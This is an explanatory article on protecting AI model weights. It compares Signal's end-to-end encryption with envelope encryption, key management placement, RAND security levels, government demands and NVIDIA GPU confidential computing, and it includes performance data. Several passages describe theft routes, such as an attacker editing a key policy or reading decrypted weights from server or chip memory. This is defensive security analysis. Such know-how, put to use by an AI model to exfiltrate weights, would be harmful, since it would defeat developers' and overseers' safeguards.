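# Why End-to-End Encryption Does Not Carry Over to Model Weights

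## Why can a messaging provider avoid holding plaintext when a model developer cannot?

With end-to-end encryption, only the people communicating hold the keys, so the company running the service cannot read the messages it carries. Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage use it by default. It protects conversations from hackers and from the company's own staff. It also limits what a government can get from the company, because even under a court order the company has no readable copy of a conversation to produce.

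A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them, along with the model's design and enough hardware, can run or alter the model without the developer. A messaging company can avoid holding plaintext, meaning data in readable form, because it only has to deliver messages. A developer worried about a government seizing its models can't easily do the same with its weights, because it has to calculate with them.

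### A message from one phone to another

Suppose Alice uses Signal to write to Bob. Her message goes from her phone to the company's server, and from there to Bob's phone, as *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes. Without further protection, the company could read every message. With end-to-end encryption, Alice's phone turns the plaintext into ciphertext, which looks like random bits to anyone without the key, and Bob's phone turns it back. The two phones therefore need a shared key, and they have to agree on it through the company's server without revealing it to the company.

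Kret and Schmidt (2023), in *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol*, set out how Signal does this. Each phone generates pairs of keys, one private and one public. The private keys stay on the phone. Bob's phone uploads several public keys to the server in advance, so that Alice can write to him while he is offline. Alice's phone downloads them, checks Bob's signature, and generates a fresh key pair of its own. It then combines its private keys with Bob's public ones in a Diffie-Hellman calculation. If the private keys are a and b, the public keys are gᵃ and gᵇ for some agreed g. Alice computes (gᵇ)ᵃ and Bob computes (gᵃ)ᵇ, which are the same number, while someone who has only gᵃ and gᵇ has no practical way to find it with an ordinary computer. The phones do this three or four times with different pairs. Alice's phone also generates a further secret, SS, and locks it with another of Bob's public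 keys, of a type meant to withstand quantum computers. A one-way function, KDF, then condenses all of it into a single key:

SK = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ SS)

where each DH is the result of one Diffie-Hellman calculation and ‖ means joining the numbers end to end. Alice's phone sends her public keys, the locked secret and the encrypted message. Bob's phone repeats the calculation with his private keys, arrives at the same SK and decrypts. The server has handled public keys and ciphertext, and it cannot work out SK from those.

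After that, the phones keep changing the key. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) describes a scheme in which every message has its own key. Both phones can delete each key after use, and nobody can calculate earlier keys from later ones. Someone who recorded the ciphertext today and stole the keys from Bob's phone next month could not use them to decrypt it, though Bob may have kept the message itself.

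This protection depends on Alice and Bob verifying each other's keys, because a dishonest server could give Alice a false set in place of Bob's. Kret and Schmidt warn that users who never authenticate each other have no cryptographic guarantee of whom they are talking to. Alice and Bob can verify the keys by comparing fingerprints or scanning a QR code. A hostile server can then still refuse to deliver messages, or withhold the single-use keys that give the first message extra protection against later key theft, but it cannot read what they write.

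### Unable and unwilling

In March, Signal (2026) published its response to a federal grand jury subpoena in Washington that asked when the accounts behind 37 phone numbers were created and when they last connected. Seven of the accounts did not exist, and Signal had no data for the period in question on another 24. It supplied the times for the remaining six. In response to an earlier, wider order, Signal (2021) explained through its lawyers that "by design" it had almost none of the categories of information requested. Encryption accounts for only part of this, since a provider can encrypt every message and still log who wrote to whom. Signal's *Government Requests* page attributes the rest to a decision not to collect much of the data that other services log.

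Signal did not defy any of these orders. Graham Cluley's *This is how little Signal knows about its privacy-loving users* quotes the American Civil Liberties Union, which stressed that Signal's maker, then Open Whisper Systems, complied with a subpoena it received in 2016. The company had very little to hand over. If a company has the data, or could get it, and refuses to provide it, a court can fine the company or hold its officers in contempt, and new management can give way. But no penalty can make a company hand over messages it is unable to read.

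A provider that cannot produce past messages may still be able to change its app to expose future ones, however. Knodel and colleagues recall that Apple and Facebook won praise in 2016 for refusing to build weaknesses into their encryption systems. Both companies employed engineers who could have written the code, so they were unwilling rather than unable to do it.

### Weights in storage and in use

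Model weights are stored as files, which a developer can encrypt. A thief who copies the encrypted files without the key gets nothing of immediate use. This is called encryption at rest, and it protects weights much as it protects other stored files, as long as nobody runs the model.

To run the model, the developer has to load it. A program on an ordinary server reads the files, decrypts them and copies the weights into the memory of accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs) that do the arithmetic. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, points out that in a typical setup the program on the server's main processor handles the weights as well as the user's text. Protecting only the accelerator would therefore leave a readable copy of the weights elsewhere on the server.

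The arithmetic itself is mostly matrix multiplication. A model consists of layers, and the basic operation in a layer is

y = Wx

where x is a list of numbers representing the input, W is a table of weights, and y is the output, which goes on to the next layer. Take a tiny W with rows (2, −1) and (0, 3), and let x = (4, 1). The first output is 2×4 − 1×1 = 7 and the second is 0×4 + 3×1 = 3, so y = (7, 3). One run through all the layers is a forward pass. A language model needs roughly one forward pass for every word or fragment of a word that it writes.

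The sum uses the actual value of each entry of W. An ordinary cipher would replace the 2 and the −1 with random-looking bits, and multiplying those by x would give numbers unrelated to 7. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, concludes that the weights have to be decrypted during the computation because the operations need direct access to their values. Methods for computing on encrypted or split weights exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged those for encrypted weights too immature for models of this size. Signal's server has no comparable step, because it forwards ciphertext to an address and never needs the content.

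The developer also cannot decrypt the weights briefly and then re-encrypt them. Requests arrive constantly, and generating each word of an answer uses the weights again, so they stay decrypted in accelerator memory for as long as the model is in service. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes weights as files that "must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used", and identifies this need for constant availability as what sets them apart from other valuable software.

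Training makes heavier demands, because it changes W as well as reading it. Suppose the correct output for the input above was t = (6, 3). The model's error is y − t = (1, 0). A simple training step measures the loss as half the sum of the squared errors and moves each weight in the direction that reduces it:

W_new = W − η(y − t)xᵀ

Here η is a small number that sets the step size, and (y − t)xᵀ is the table formed by multiplying each output's error by each input. In the example, its rows are (4, 1) and (0, 0). With η = 0.05, the new W has rows (1.8, −1.05) and (0, 3), and the first output for the same input falls from 7 to 6.15, closer to the target of 6. In a model with many layers, computing the correction for an early layer also requires the weights of the layers after it. Each later batch of examples starts from the W left by the batch before it.

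A model developer has no finished file to encrypt until training ends, and training takes a long time. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion weights, built for the South Korean government's "sovereign AI" project. Its developers planned about 70 days of initial training on 512 Nvidia B200 accelerators, and the weights would ordinarily be in plaintext on those machines throughout. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a developer that finishes training on unprotected hardware still has an unencrypted copy of the final weights before it prepares an encrypted one for deployment.

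Training data has to be readable because the example's input x and its correct answer t both appear in the same update formula. A developer could store its data encrypted, but it has to decrypt each batch before training on it.

### How much there is to protect

A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. The largest models take up more than that, even though developers often store each weight in less than a byte. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them in a 4-bit format. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the files at 1,561 gigabytes and kept a complete set on each of the four machines in its deployment.

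No single accelerator chip can hold all of Kimi K3's weights. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a setup that spreads one working copy over 16 chips, with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one word, but the selection changes from word to word, so all of them have to stay loaded. Access to the whole group would therefore yield the full model, though a single chip would yield only a fraction. A developer with many customers runs many such groups, each with its own full copy. By comparison, the secret that protects a Signal message is 32 bytes long and exists on two phones.

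### The developer is an endpoint

End-to-end encryption protects data from whoever sits between the endpoints, but not from the endpoints themselves. Police who want Alice's message can get it from Bob or from his unlocked phone. A messaging company can avoid holding plaintext because its job is only to carry messages between endpoints. A model developer has to operate the endpoints. It creates the weights on its own or rented machines, stores them, and loads them on accelerators to serve customers. Whenever it trains or runs the model, the plaintext weights are on hardware under its direction. Encrypting the link between its storage and its accelerators keeps out eavesdroppers, but the developer still controls both ends.

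The arithmetic requires some chip to hold W in usable form, but the developer's staff need not be able to copy W off that chip. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the possibility of keeping weights out of the owner's direct reach from the start of training, though they leave the design of such a system to others. Any such system would rely on a few existing tools. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which chip and software are running, which someone elsewhere can check before releasing a secret. A key management service (KMS) stores keys and decrypts only for requests that its policy allows, and the policy can require an attestation from a TEE.

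How much such tools could do against a government depends on its demand, which can take three forms. Compelled disclosure is an order to hand over data, keys or weights, as in the subpoena to Signal. Compelled operation is an order to run a model for the government while the weights stay with the developer. For instance, a ministry might require a developer to run a million intercepted emails through its model and return the summaries. Compelled alteration is an order to change a model, its software or its safeguards. The nearest example from encryption is the British notice requiring Apple to keep its ability to read iCloud accounts. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that a tribunal confirmed the notice's existence in November.

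A developer locked out of its own weights could respond to an order to disclose them much as Signal does. But it could still obey an order to run the model, because its business depends on running it. It could also obey an order to alter the system if it kept the means to retrain its models and replace the software around them, as developers routinely do.

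## What does encrypting stored weights achieve?

Encrypting stored weights lets a developer concentrate on guarding a short key instead of terabytes of files. But the developer can still use that key, so encryption at rest protects weights much better against thieves than against an order to the developer to decrypt them.

### A key for the weights and a key for the key

The usual method, envelope encryption, works with two keys. A program generates a random data key, typically 32 bytes long, and encrypts the weights with it. A KMS holds a second key, the wrapping key, and encrypts ("wraps") the data key with that. The developer then stores two things:

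E(data key, weights) and E(wrapping key, data key)

where E(k, m) means m encrypted with key k. A server that needs to load the model fetches both and sends the wrapped data key to the KMS. If the policy allows the request, the KMS unwraps the data key and returns it over a protected connection. The server then decrypts the weights itself.

With a model the size of Kimi K3, the KMS handles 32 bytes while the server decrypts 1,561 gigabytes. The developer can replace the wrapping key quickly, because only the data key has to be wrapped again. Replacing the wrapping key doesn't help if someone already has the data key, which decrypts every copy encrypted with it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that ciphers have limits on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and that weights are large enough to exceed them. AES-GCM, a standard way of encrypting files, can encrypt at most about 69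 gigabytes in a single operation, so Kimi K3 would need at least 23 operations.

A KMS often keeps its wrapping keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts internally and never releases the key. An intruder on one of the developer's servers then cannot copy the wrapping key. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, decrypting the weights now requires authorization under the KMS's policy rather than knowledge of the key. The developer can log each use of that authorization and withdraw it. But anyone who can grant authorization can also get the weights.

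### Where to put the KMS

The most convenient place to keep the wrapping key is with the cloud company that hosts the model, which usually offers a key management service (KMS). Some of these services can already check that a request comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE). In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a developer keeps its encrypted weights in Amazon's S3 storage and its wrapping key in Amazon's KMS, and an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, edits the key's policy to allow decryption from the attacker's own account, and decrypts the weights without breaking the cipher or the hardware.

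The cloud company is a risk too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that it has physical and network access to its own KMS and could bypass the developer's policy. It also stores the ciphertext. A government might therefore serve its order on the cloud company without involving the developer.

Alternatively, the developer can run its own KMS, either in its own building or with a different cloud company. Someone who takes over the account where the weights are stored then can no longer edit the policy. But building a secure KMS is difficult. It has to protect the keys, secure a connection that may cross the internet, and check attestations correctly. A mistake in checking attestations could let a malicious program pass for an approved one.

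The developer can also put the KMS inside the TEE that runs the model. The TEE generates the key, which never leaves it, so there is no outside policy to edit and no external connection to intercept. However, some TEEs have no storage that survives a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping one running permanently, with the key in its encrypted memory. If that machine lost power, a developer with no other copy of the key would lose access to its own stored weights.

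### An administrator with a court order

Now suppose the administrator is a loyal employee whose account has not been hacked, and a court orders the company to disclose its weights. She can take the same steps as the attacker. The company wrote the rule that only an approved TEE may decrypt the weights, and it can change that rule in minutes. So it could not truthfully tell the court that it was unable to comply. Signal could truthfully say this about Alice's messages, because no policy change would give it her key.

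Moving the KMS to the developer's own machine shuts out the cloud company, but the order is addressed to the developer, whose staff run the machine, so the move makes little difference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the KMS for especially risky models offline and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt weights. That would give a thief fewer chances, but a company under order can connect the KMS itself.

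A key that exists only inside a TEE would at least rule out the policy edit. The government would then have to ask for something else, such as a change to the software in the TEE or a plaintext copy left over from training.

### RAND's security levels

The research organization RAND created the most widely used scale for the security of weights. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and defined five security levels. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND focused on weights because they contain the results of all the computing, data and research that went into a model, and a thief could use them without restrictions or monitoring.

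For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommended confidential computing where it is available. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND asked for a TEE that resists physical attack, an encryption key that the TEE generates and keeps, and software that the developer has fixed in advance, audited and signed. They conclude that this effectively requires the developer to put the KMS inside the TEE. A cloud company's KMS would therefore not qualify, however well it was run.

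According to SecurityWeek, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to deploy. One of those measures was hardware that decrypts weights for processing but never releases the plaintext.

In March 2026, a non-profit task force published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which aims to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, weights would reach the accelerator encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt them. Machines with access to weights would sit in an isolated zone with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, so a thief who got past every other defence would still need a long time to copy a model. Copying Kimi K3 at one megabyte per second, for example, would take 18 days. According to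 the draft, current accelerators don't meet its requirements.

These levels measure how hard weights are to steal. RAND limited its study to theft, copying and mimicry, so we can infer little from a high level about what a developer could do if its own government demanded the weights. The draft standard, for instance, lets companies use encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed the bandwidth limit, and a company that had to deliver its weights could use the same procedure. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. A developer that needed such help would rely on its government to protect the weights from foreign spies, even though that government might want the weights itself.

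### What developers disclose

Frontier developers have published more about how to protect weights than about how they protect their own. The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a reference design rather than a description of the systems that run Claude. The SL5 draft thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions but notes that this doesn't imply endorsement. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had tightened security around their most capable models but gave no details. None of these documents reveals where either company keeps its wrapping keys or how many people can edit the policies on those keys.

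After the 2025 paper appeared, critics accused Anthropic of falling short of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the security it promises for its models. They argued that a senior executive at a cloud company hosting Claude could send someone to read the weights from a running server's memory, and that ordinary data centers could not prevent this. Others replied that the critics had not examined the cloud companies' controls on their own staff, and that some of these companies also run top-secret systems for the US government. Both sides were largely guessing about Anthropic's actual arrangements. The critics' basic point about physical access is hard to dismiss, and better encryption of stored files would not stop such an attack, because the weights in a running server's memory are already decrypted.

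### Stealing the files and waiting

Encrypted weights can still be worth stealing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief keeps the ciphertext until it can be decrypted. Someone might break into the KMS, find a weakness in the cipher or build a powerful enough quantum computer. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

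Similarly, a government could use legal orders to seize the encrypted files now and obtain the data key five years later, as long as the developer still had the wrapping key. A developer can prevent this by destroying the wrapping key when it retires a model, which makes every stored copy unreadable unless an unwrapped copy of the data key survives somewhere. Destroying the wrapping key after receiving an order would probably be illegal.

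The harm from later decryption depends on how long the secret stays sensitive. A spy's identity may be just as sensitive in ten years, whereas a ten-year-old model would probably have little commercial value. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so ten years later.

### The cipher on the files and the exchange that carries the key

Developers normally encrypt stored weights with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The standard cipher, AES, has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys when the key is 32 bytes long. A computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. A large quantum computer could cut the search to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far too many to be practical.

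The KMS and the server use public-key cryptography when the KMS sends the data key. They first agree on a session key, much as Alice's and Bob's phones do. In designs with a TEE, the TEE also sends a temporary public key, which the KMS uses to encrypt the data key. A spy who recorded this traffic and also stole the encrypted files could wait for someone to break the public-key methods, then recover the data key and read the weights without breaking AES. A spy with only the files would have to break AES or get into the KMS.

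AI models found new attacks on both symmetric and public-key cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an improved attack on a reduced-round version of AES, a symmetric cipher. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds (14 with a 32-byte key), and researchers often test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The attack doesn't affect AES as deployed, so it doesn't make encrypted weights less safe.

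The public-key results matter more. A large quantum computer could break today's common methods, including Diffie-Hellman, so organizations are replacing them with post-quantum ones. The main US standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking some of these problems when the lattice has extra algebraic structure, as it does in both standards.

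A panel of cryptographers had examined the work before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Its running time grows as

n^O(log n)

where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice and the number of blocks stays fixed. That is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected, which means that enlarging the blocks adds less security than they had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. Against the smallest versions of both, the panel put the cost far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Previously known attacks are much cheaper, and those are already impractical.

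The panel expects others to improve the attack but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. It still advises organizations to continue the switch, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort. It also recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. Signal's key agreement is a hybrid that mixes Diffie-Hellman results with a post-quantum secret. Most use of ML-KEM on the web is also hybrid. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, ML-KEM now protects about 70% of browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older algorithm. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them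 faster.

A separate set of discoveries affects cryptography already in use. US agencies disclosed their existence on December 2 but said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery the agency had learned of was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice work. The official would not name the algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI then said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography. This suggests that the problem lies in public-key methods, because the new standards replace those and leave AES in place.

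Delivery of the data key is therefore more likely to be the weak point for stored weights than the encryption of the files. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, starting with critical systems. The move will protect keys sent from then on. If a spy may have recorded an earlier delivery, the developer can re-encrypt its weights with a new data key, but that won't protect files the spy has already copied.

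## How does confidential computing protect weights inside a GPU?

Once a server has the data key, it decrypts the weights. On an ordinary machine, anyone who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), although the cloud company can still switch the machine off. NVIDIA introduced a version for GPUs in 2023 with the H100, a Hopper chip, and kept it in the newer Blackwell chips.

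NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM and Ohio State University, worked out much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They altered the open-source parts of NVIDIA's software to log its exchanges with an H100, then compared the logs with NVIDIA's patents.

### The CPU's part

The program that loads the weights and directs the GPU runs on the server's main processor, the CPU, so the CPU needs a TEE too. NVIDIA's system relies on the confidential virtual machines that Intel and AMD build into their server CPUs. A virtual machine is a complete operating system running on a share of a server, and the host software that manages the server can normally read its memory. The CPU prevents this by encrypting a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never receives. Programs inside the virtual machine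 still work with plaintext, but anyone who reads the server's memory chips finds ciphertext.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes an arrangement in which the weights first appear in plaintext on the CPU. Software in the virtual machine sends attestations from the CPU and the GPU to a key broker (a KMS), which compares them with approved measurements. If they match, the broker sends the data key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights. This falls short of the draft SL5 standard, which would let only the accelerator decrypt them.

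### Starting the GPU

The broker's check is useful only if the GPU started in a known state. An administrator switches the GPU to confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. On that reset, a small processor on the GPU, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), starts before the others. Permanent code in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the FSP's software and runs it only if the signature is valid.

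Next, NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine sends the software for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The FSP checks the first part of that software, which then checks the rest. All of it passes through memory that the host can alter, but an altered copy would fail the signature check. No weights have reached the GPU yet.

The driver and the GSP also agree on a shared secret. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this step as a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the same kind of calculation that Alice's and Bob's phones perform. On an H100, the secret yields 44 session keys: six for the GSP, six for a security processor called SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU.

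According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 sets up a protected region covering most of the GPU's memory and produces the GPU's attestation. Speakers at a 2023 NVIDIA conference said the FSP does this instead. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor does it, but they considered the difference unimportant for security because both are in the trusted part of the GPU.

The attestation contains 64 records with hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings. The GPU signs it with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at the factory. A verifier compares the hashes with those NVIDIA publishes for approved versions. If they match, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and the driver accepts work only after that. This process assumes that NVIDIA's signing keys are safe.

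In ordinary use, the host can read the GPU's memory and many of its control registers, which store settings and status. In confidential mode, a hardware firewall blocks access to the protected region of memory and to most registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main register window. Outside confidential mode, 7.94% of them returned a value, but in confidential mode only 0.02% did, or 1,042 positions. NVIDIA has not documented what those positions contain, and the researchers urged it to do so.

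### Moving a weight to the GPU

The virtual machine has decrypted the 2 in the top row of W, the small table of weights from the first section, but the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. NVIDIA's software therefore re-encrypts the 2 and the weights around it with a session key and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the host can also read. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU, decrypts it, and writes the 2 into the protected region.

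Someone tapping the PCIe connection would record only ciphertext. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also attaches a tag that exposes tampering. Both ends count their messages, so the GPU rejects an old message that an attacker resends.

The GPU's arithmetic units read the weights as plaintext. Once a unit has used the protected region of memory, the hardware stops it from reaching any memory outside that region. Results leave through an engine that encrypts them. Before anyone else can see the GPU's memory, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes the protected region.

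### What the researchers could not inspect

Part of this account is inferred, because weights travel to the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on a GPU, and CUDA's main components are closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch session keys and call encryption functions, which is consistent with the route above, but they could not follow the data itself. Of the six types of traffic they examined, CUDA's, which includes the weights, was the only one whose secrecy and integrity they marked as unknown. They also could not read the source code of the software on the FSP, the GSP or SEC2.

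On the other routes, NVIDIA encrypts most of the content but not always the information around it. The host can read the headers on commands to the GSP, and could change them to make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder commands. The duration of a transfer gives a rough idea of its size. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so the signal it sends when it has finished wiping memory is unprotected, and the host could tamper with it. None of these flaws exposed any weights. The researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

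The virtual machine is probably a bigger risk. It contains a whole operating system and the program that serves the model, and it has full control over the GPU. An attacker who breaks into it can read the weights without attacking the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines. Attestation can show that the approved program is running, but NVIDIA acknowledges that the program may still have vulnerabilities.

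### Hopper and Blackwell

GPUs that share a large model exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Hopper's original confidential mode covers a single GPU. A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. It leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed, so someone who can tap those links could read whatever the GPUs send each other.

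Blackwell chips have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Software support came later. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that up to eight Blackwell GPUs could share one confidential virtual machine, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still limited Blackwell to one GPU (NVIDIA, 2025). A forum user later reported a working system with eight B200s, and Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

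Several customers can also share a Blackwell server. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that the operator of an eight-GPU B300 server could divide it into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. They ran two customers side by side, each with two GPUs. But the host controls the software that programs the NVLink switches, and a customer's attestation doesn't cover that software or the routes it sets, so the customer has to trust the host about where its traffic can go.

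Sources disagree about whether these GPUs encrypt their own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, while Yin and Wang write that a firewall protects the memory without encryption. NVIDIA's own wording is imprecise. It calls GPU workloads "memory-encrypted" in its zero-trust article, and Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting GPU memory but never describe such encryption.

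NVIDIA states in the release notes that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but makes no such statement about the B200 or the Hopper chips. The difference makes sense because the RTX PRO 6000's memory is in separate chips on the circuit board, where someone could attach a probe. The H100, B200 and B300 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is inside the same package as the processor. NVIDIA left the H100's HBM unencrypted because it considered the package safe from common tapping tools.

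The same is probably true of the B200 and B300, although Yin and Wang base their statement about Blackwell on research into the H100. If so, the weights are in HBM as plaintext, behind a firewall. An attacker might be able to read them by opening the package, and NVIDIA doesn't claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

### What the protection costs

Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang, of the company Phala, found that large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU. When several GPUs work together, encrypting NVLink traffic adds to the slowdown.

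Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that each piece of work the CPU submits to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. The delay at each step of generating text is then roughly

extra time = number of submissions × 12 µs

The serving software made about 185 submissions per step with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, for a predicted delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, which cut output by a third. Bundling submissions can remove most of this delay.

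Yin and Wang traced the loss on a B300 to a different kind of crossing, rather than to launching work on the GPU. At every step, the serving software copied several small pieces of data to the GPU. These copies took 44 times longer than normal and accounted for nearly all of the slowdown. The two teams tested different models on different chips, so both could be right about their own systems. In both cases, the remedy is to make the GPU wait for the CPU less often.

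*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports performance losses of 4–8% on the older H100, which shrank as the GPU handled more text at once. For Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. The table compares NVIDIA's detailed results with those of the other two teams. A token is a word or part of a word.

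| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 2,048-token answers | about 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | 14% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% less output |
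| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | typically about 1% less output |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, limited request rate | 1% less output |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, standard software | 13% less output |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B, standard software | 28% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13% longer per step |
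| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% longer per step |

NVIDIA's 98% is close to its best case. Only two of the 14 settings it tested reached that level, and the average loss was 3.9%. That average is still much smaller than the largest losses in the table, and much of the difference comes from software. NVIDIA used serving software adapted to confidential mode, as did Asad and Grunseid in their best results. Yin and Wang mostly tested vLLM, a popular serving program, with its standard settings. In one of their comparisons, changing one setting cut the loss for Qwen3.6-27B from 21% to 9%. Yin and Wang caution that their B300 figures come from single runs.

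Faster chips lose proportionally more performance, because the arithmetic takes less time while the crossings take as long as before. The same software and model lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. Loading weights can also be slow. vLLM's default method took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a confidential B300, and a redesigned loader cut this to 8.4 seconds.

A well-tuned service might therefore lose about 3% of its output. A developer running it on 100,000 GPUs would need roughly 3,100 more to make up the loss, which is expensive but not prohibitive.

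### Does it reach frontier scale?

Eight B300s have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold all 1,561 gigabytes of Kimi K3 in one protected domain for serving. Eight H200s, with 1,128 gigabytes, and eight B200s, with about 1,460, could not hold it all.

Training is harder because it involves many more chips. The 512 B200s planned for A.X K2 would fill 64 eight-GPU servers, and the largest training runs use many thousands of chips. In such clusters, a network card usually reads a GPU's memory directly through GPUDirect RDMA, which NVIDIA lists as incompatible with confidential mode. In that mode, data sent between GPUs in different servers has to pass through a CPU in each server.

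That detour uses the slow connection between CPU and GPU. Yin and Wang measured it on a B300 at 11 gigabytes per second for a single process, compared with 55 normally. Moving 10 gigabytes would take 0.9 seconds instead of 0.2, and data sent between servers has to cross this connection at both ends. Running several transfers in parallel recovers part of the lost speed. The developer also has to encrypt traffic between servers, because NVIDIA's design doesn't cover the network.

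Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. Their training tests used at most eight GPUs and about 43 billion weights, a sixteenth of A.X K2's size. The 11–13% loss they measured with 16-bit numbers is therefore a poor guide to the loss in a frontier training run.

A standard called TDISP could let a GPU or a network card access a confidential virtual machine's protected memory directly. The virtual machine would check the device's attestation before admitting it to its TEE. The CPU, the GPU and the network card would all have to support the standard. Linux gained initial support for the underlying link encryption and device checks in February 2026, according to Gu and colleagues. In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support they needed was not yet shipping for their system.

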